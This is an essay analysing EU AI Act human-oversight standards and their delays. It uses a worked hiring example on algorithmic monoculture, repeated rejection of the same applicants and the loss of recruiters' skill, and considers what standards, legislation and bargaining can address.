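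The code also deals with a different kind of oversight, "risk oversight", which concerns how a company supervises its own risk management. It doesn't help a lender decide how many refusals one employee can review.

The European Commission has suggested issuing guidance as a stopgap, and this could deal with that more directly. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include both of the main articles on oversight. It sets no date for these guidelines, though it sets a date of 1 August 2027 for those on how the Act fits with product safety laws.

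So far the European Commission has mostly offered more general help. In late 2025 it listed the code of practice, various guidelines and templates, and a service desk that answers questions about the Act. That December it also held three workshops on which systems count as high-risk. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the Commission's AI Office had still published no guidance specifically on AI agents. The Commission can write guidance quickly because it doesn't need a vote by national standards bodies. But a company that follows the guidance gets no presumption of conformity, and a court can disagree with the Commission's reading.

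In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The focus on agents is sensible, since much of the existing work on oversight assumes that a person reviews one output at a time. NIST holds no votes, which removes one source of delay, but a European provider that followed one of its documents would still have to prove on its own that its product meets Article 14.

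On 6 November 2026, CEN and CENELEC announced the approval of the European Agile Specification, a new type of document meant to bring technical solutions to market sooner. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, explains in *European Agile Specification* that such a document could give a presumption of conformity, unlike the code or guidance. KAN's *Pilot phase for European Agile Specifications* adds that a committee might start a project without deciding which type of document it will produce. An oversight text could then appear early as a specification and become a full standard once the methods are settled. This comes too late to fix the present delay, but it might suit tests for automation bias, which researchers are still working out.

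### Whether the time was well spent

Defenders of the slow procedure can point out that JTC 21 used the time to replace an international text that didn't suit the Act, and that the finished standard binds every national member, unlike a code of practice or a guideline. The Commission's review also suggests that publishing the early drafts would have given companies legal certainty about requirements too vague to test.

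Critics of the delay are right that Article 14 has had little practical content in the meantime. Since July 2026 the delay has mainly hurt the people these systems assess, because companies now have longer to comply. Article 14 does not protect an applicant whom a credit system wrongly refuses in early 2027, and it may not protect someone whose lender uses an exempt system even in 2029.

The new dates weaken the case for skipping the formal vote on the oversight standard. If the draft takes as long as EN 18286 did from the start of the enquiry to citation, the Commission will cite it in late July 2027, about four months before the rules for credit and hiring begin. Skipping the vote could bring that forward to March. CEN and CENELEC agreed on this shortcut when the rules were less than ten months away, but they now have time to answer the comments first.

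That choice would give providers four months instead of nine to adapt their products to the final text and test them with overseers. Four months is short for a company starting from scratch, but the draft has been on sale since August 2026, so a provider can begin with the parts that are unlikely to change, such as a working override and a way to reopen closed decisions.

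## Whether standards can address effects that no single system causes

A supplier that follows a cited oversight standard could provide the same hiring system to 500 employers, each with trained recruiters who can question a score, override it and stop the system. In this example, the system screens out 60% of applicants at each employer, and 100,000 people each apply to 20 of the employers. If the 20 decisions were independent, about four people would be screened out by all 20. If all 20 employers used the same scores and the same threshold, 60,000 people would be screened out by all of them.

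The overseers at each company can't see that other companies are rejecting the same applicant. For example, a recruiter at one company sees that an applicant with unusual job titles has narrowly missed the threshold. Rejecting the applicant is defensible because many others scored higher, but the recruiter doesn't know that 19 other companies have just done the same. A test with planted errors wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because no single rejection is clearly an error.

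The recruiters also change, as people who spent years reading applications before the system arrived retire and are replaced by people who have only checked applications that already carry a score. Each employer can pass a yearly test of how well its overseers work with the system, even as fewer people in the profession can judge an application without it. Eventually no unaided recruiters are left for comparison, and an employer that wants to leave the supplier struggles to find anyone who can do the job.

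### How realistic the example is

The first effect exists in a milder form. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, using data from pymetrics, a supplier whose software scores people on how they play a set of online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. A rough calculation from the software's average rejection rate of 42% gives about 3% if the decisions were independent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with roughly 0.02% on the same assumption. The paper's own comparison, which accounts for differences in rejection rates between positions, also found more repeated rejection than chance predicts.

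One likely reason is that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so the software reuses their results. By contrast, when the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the rejections looked independent.

Nobody in the pymetrics data was shut out of the whole market. The researchers simulated 939 applicants applying for every job, and even the least successful was recommended by 52 of the 495 models. The study covers only one supplier and can't show whether rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs.

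Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a firm whose first choice is already hired takes the next person on its list. This is a good argument about how many people go without jobs, but it matters less to someone at the bottom of every list. Bommasani and colleagues point out that long unemployment makes later interviews less likely, so concentrating rejections on the same people can do extra harm even if the total stays the same.

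Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms using separate, less accurate methods. Switching suppliers may not help much, because products built on the same pre-trained model can repeat the same errors (*Algorithmic Pluralism*, 2023).

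Evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

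### Losing influence without a failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. If AI takes over more of that work, people can lose influence even though no system malfunctions. A company that keeps strict oversight becomes slower and more expensive than rivals that drop it, so competition discourages oversight. There is also less reason to invest in human skills once AI can do the work more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible.

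*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this forecast and a similar one, and says that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the hiring example depends only on the first step of the argument, that human skill can decline even while every system has sound oversight. This step is plausible whatever happens to humanity as a whole.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as having no single agent or event behind it. It concludes that much of managing such a loss consists of deciding how society integrates AI and making sure that people's economic needs are met, and an override button contributes little to either.

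### What the law lets a standard cover

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for requirements that are already in the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, includes a clause that goes beyond those requirements, recommending that providers identify and reduce the environmental impact of their systems. The table that links the draft's clauses to the AI Act leaves this clause out, so a provider gains no legal advantage by following it.

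A clause on repeated rejection would have the same weakness unless an article of the Act already covers the problem. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights. It clearly applies if the hiring system screens out mostly older women at all 500 employers, because that is a risk of discrimination. Someone who is rejected by all of them because of unusual job titles has a weaker case, since job titles are not a protected characteristic.

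Article 72 may offer a better basis. It requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The draft of EN 18286 includes the same requirement, with notes on feedback loops and dependencies between systems, and its table links the clause to Article 72. The supplier in the example sells one product to 500 employers, so a pattern across those employers is arguably part of how its own product performs. But if the employers used ten suppliers whose products all relied on the same language model, no supplier could see the whole pattern in its own data.

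The loss of skill is harder to fit under the existing articles. Article 14 might require a supplier to consider whether its customers' recruiters are getting worse at overseeing the system, but no article deals with the skills of a whole profession. The law therefore limits what standards can cover, though less than it first appears, and only legislators can remove the remaining limit.

### The Commission's checklist

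The European Commission paraphrases criterion 1.2.18 of the checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC as meaning that requirements should be on product design and properties, "not set to an economic operator and its competence or resources". If this were read strictly and applied to employers as well as suppliers, it would rule out any clause on how many recruiters an employer has or how often they practise without the system.

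The criterion seems less strict in practice. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to supply the resources its quality management system needs, including competent people and time, and to ensure that its staff are competent. The draft's table links the clause on resources to Article 17, which itself requires resource management, but doesn't list the clause on competence. If both clauses are in the published text, the Commission has cited a standard with requirements of the kind the criterion discourages.

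According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), the checklist is compulsory for standards Europe develops by itself. But item 1.2.18 isn't among the four main reasons the document lists for recent failures. A clause on repeated rejection would more likely fail because there is no agreed, reproducible test for it.

Most of the headings in the oversight draft fit the criterion. Override functions, alerts and training material come with the product. The heading on the competency of people who review biometric matches concerns the deployer's staff, but Article 14 requires them to be competent. "Overload and conflict" may or may not fit, depending on the clause. A clause that makes the system warn of a backlog describes a product, while one that caps the number of cases per recruiter mostly regulates the employer.

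Drafters can also turn some requirements on people into product features. For example, a harmonised standard could hardly oblige employers to give recruiters two hours of unaided practice a week, but it could require the system to hide the score on some applications until the recruiter has recorded a judgement. The employer could then use these records to check whether its recruiters' unaided judgement was getting worse.

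### Questions for legislation and bargaining

The unions object that a standards committee shouldn't settle matters that employers and workers negotiate. Negotiation works well for the recruiters in the example, because they have an employer to bargain with. A works council could agree that the recruiters judge one application in ten without the system.

Bargaining works less well for the applicants. They don't work for any of the 500 employers, so the unions there have no mandate to represent them, and 500 separate agreements wouldn't create a limit on repeated rejection. Bargaining probably can't set that limit, but legislators could.

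Roberts and Ziosi note that standards deal with some effects on outsiders, such as pollution, and that the aim is to bring the harmful activity to the best level. Somebody has to choose that level, and in hiring the choice determines who bears the burden of the system's mistakes. Employers could pay recruiters to read more applications, or applicants could go on being rejected.

A standard can at least require a provider to consult the people concerned. The draft of EN 18286 says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a provider that consults nobody can still conform. An example attached to this clause calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage workers, but the example is not a requirement.

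### Fundamental rights in a product standard

Defenders of a broader role for standards have a good reply to all three obstacles. Product standards under the AI Act are already meant to protect fundamental rights, which are no easier to measure than fairness in a job market. If drafters can write standards that protect those rights, they might also be able to write standards for job-market fairness.

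CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, extends the method of product safety to rights. The provider identifies what could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, reduces the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria for that decision, but the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. An annex on setting such criteria for interference with fundamental rights is only informative.

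The supplier of the hiring system could therefore accept wrongly screening out up to 3% of suitable applicants at any one employer. It could add a second criterion for people screened out at ten or more employers. The draft's scope is broad enough to allow the second criterion, since it covers risks to rights "associated with an AI system" throughout its life. But the scope doesn't mention combined effects, and a supplier that set only the first criterion might well conform.

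The definitions support arguments both for and against covering such effects. Those in the draft of EN 18286 include harm to groups, mention societal harm, and count the number of people affected towards severity. They borrow heavily from an earlier version of the risk draft. But the risk draft's own definition of "state of the art" doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental. A supplier could argue that measuring rejections across employers is experimental, because Bommasani and colleagues were the first to do it with a supplier's real decisions.

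The work on fundamental rights is evidence that a standards committee can write a procedure for a social question. But the drafters left each provider to set the limit, so this work doesn't show whether a committee could set it.

### Standards on society, values and wellbeing

Some voluntary documents go further than the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, explains that an organisation does the assessment at design, at deployment and after significant changes, with input from the people affected. The standard includes a template and a list of possible harms and benefits. Each organisation sets its own threshold for sensitive uses, and certification is not required.

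All 500 employers could fill in the template carefully and still miss the problem. Each would describe a system that screens a few thousand people, and none would know how many of its rejected applicants had also been rejected elsewhere. The supplier could find out if it had the right to link the records, so an assessment by the supplier would be more useful than 500 by its customers.

IEEE 7000 deals with values at the design stage. Designers find out what matters to the people their system will affect, turn that into requirements and trace each requirement through to the finished product. Applicants might tell the supplier that they want a person to read their application at least occasionally, and the supplier could build that in. The standard doesn't specify what happens when employers, who pay for the system, want the opposite.

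IEEE 7010 (2020) is a recommended practice for assessing how a system affects human wellbeing, with indicators for areas such as work, education and community. It comes closest to detecting a change in the recruiters' working lives. But changes in a whole profession's skills have many causes, and one company's survey can't separate those causes.

### What earlier standards changed

The environmental management standard ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is a precedent whose effects have been measured. It requires an organisation to identify how it affects the environment, set objectives, commit to obeying environmental law and audit itself, but it sets no emission limits. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. *Decoupling of Standard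 Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities' environmental performance depended on how well they put the standard into practice.

This is encouraging for standards that only require a process, but the American facilities became better at obeying limits the government had already set. No law limits how often the same person may be rejected, so a similar standard for AI would have far fewer legal limits to reinforce. ISO 14001 also doesn't limit total pollution. A river can get dirtier as new factories open, even if every factory on it is certified. For greenhouse gases, EU law caps the combined emissions of large installations and requires each one to report its own.

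ISO 26000, on social responsibility, is a weaker precedent. Published in 2010, it covers subjects including human rights, labour practices and community involvement. It contains only guidance and isn't meant for certification, so it is hard to tell who follows it or what they changed as a result. It has had some influence on AI standards, since prEN 18228 takes its definition of "international norms of behaviour" from it. Such definitions help drafters, but they benefit an applicant only if a requirement uses them.

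### Assessing an effect, limiting it and monitoring the total

CEN-CENELEC's slides on citation use a 70-decibel limit for a slicing machine as a model of a clear requirement, which anyone with a sound meter can check. But a dozen such machines equally close to one worker would together produce about 81 decibels, even though each meets its limit. EU law on noise at work addresses this combined exposure by requiring employers to offer hearing protection when a worker's daily exposure exceeds 80 decibels.

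Much the same division would suit the hiring example:

| Task | In the hiring example | What a standard can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the effect | The supplier measures how often its customers reject the same people | A duty to measure, and a method | Legal effect, unless the Act covers the subject |
| Limit the effect | Some rejected applicants get a human reading anyway | A product function, and a test that it works | A legitimate choice of the minimum share |
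| Monitor the total | Somebody counts repeated rejections across all suppliers | Common definitions and data formats | The power to collect and link the data |

**Assessment** is the easiest of the three, and standards bodies could start on it now. A revised EN 18286 could require suppliers of hiring systems to consider repeated rejection when they monitor their products. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect. This supports putting the duty on the supplier, because the results all come from one ranking.

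A limit needs a political decision, even when the technical part is simple. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours randomisation by individual employers. An employer's hiring system could pass a random 5% of the applications it would screen out to a recruiter, without the score. Someone whom the systems at 20 employers would all screen out would then have a 64% chance that at least one recruiter read their application, and recruiters would keep getting practice at judging applications unaided. For a position with 2,400 applications, about the average at pymetrics, recruiters would read 72 extra applications, which would take less than four hours at three minutes each.

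Hedden and Raghavan object that a human reading is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. That is fair if the reading is treated as a benefit in itself, but some of these applicants would presumably be hired, and the recruiters' practice is useful either way.

The random function is a product feature, so it would fit the Commission's checklist, but the 5% share is not. An employer that turns the function on pays for the extra reading, while much of the benefit goes to people whom other employers rejected and to the profession as a whole. Under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, many employers would set the share to zero if they could. A legislator can set a minimum share for everyone, and a sector-wide agreement could set one for the recruiters' practice.

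Monitoring these effects requires a public authority. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies track how many employers depend on the same algorithms and seek access to suppliers' data. They could do their own study only because pymetrics provided data voluntarily, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring such access for researchers, as the EU does for very large online platforms.

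An authority would also have to examine the results for individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants at 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the American 80% threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a significant shortfall for Black applicants in about 11% of positions. A standard could help by requiring every supplier to record outcomes for each position in the same way, so that an authority could combine the records and still see such differences.

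At present, an EU authority would have trouble even finding the 500 employers. The AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but private employers don't have to register that they use one. The authority would have to ask the supplier for a list of its customers.
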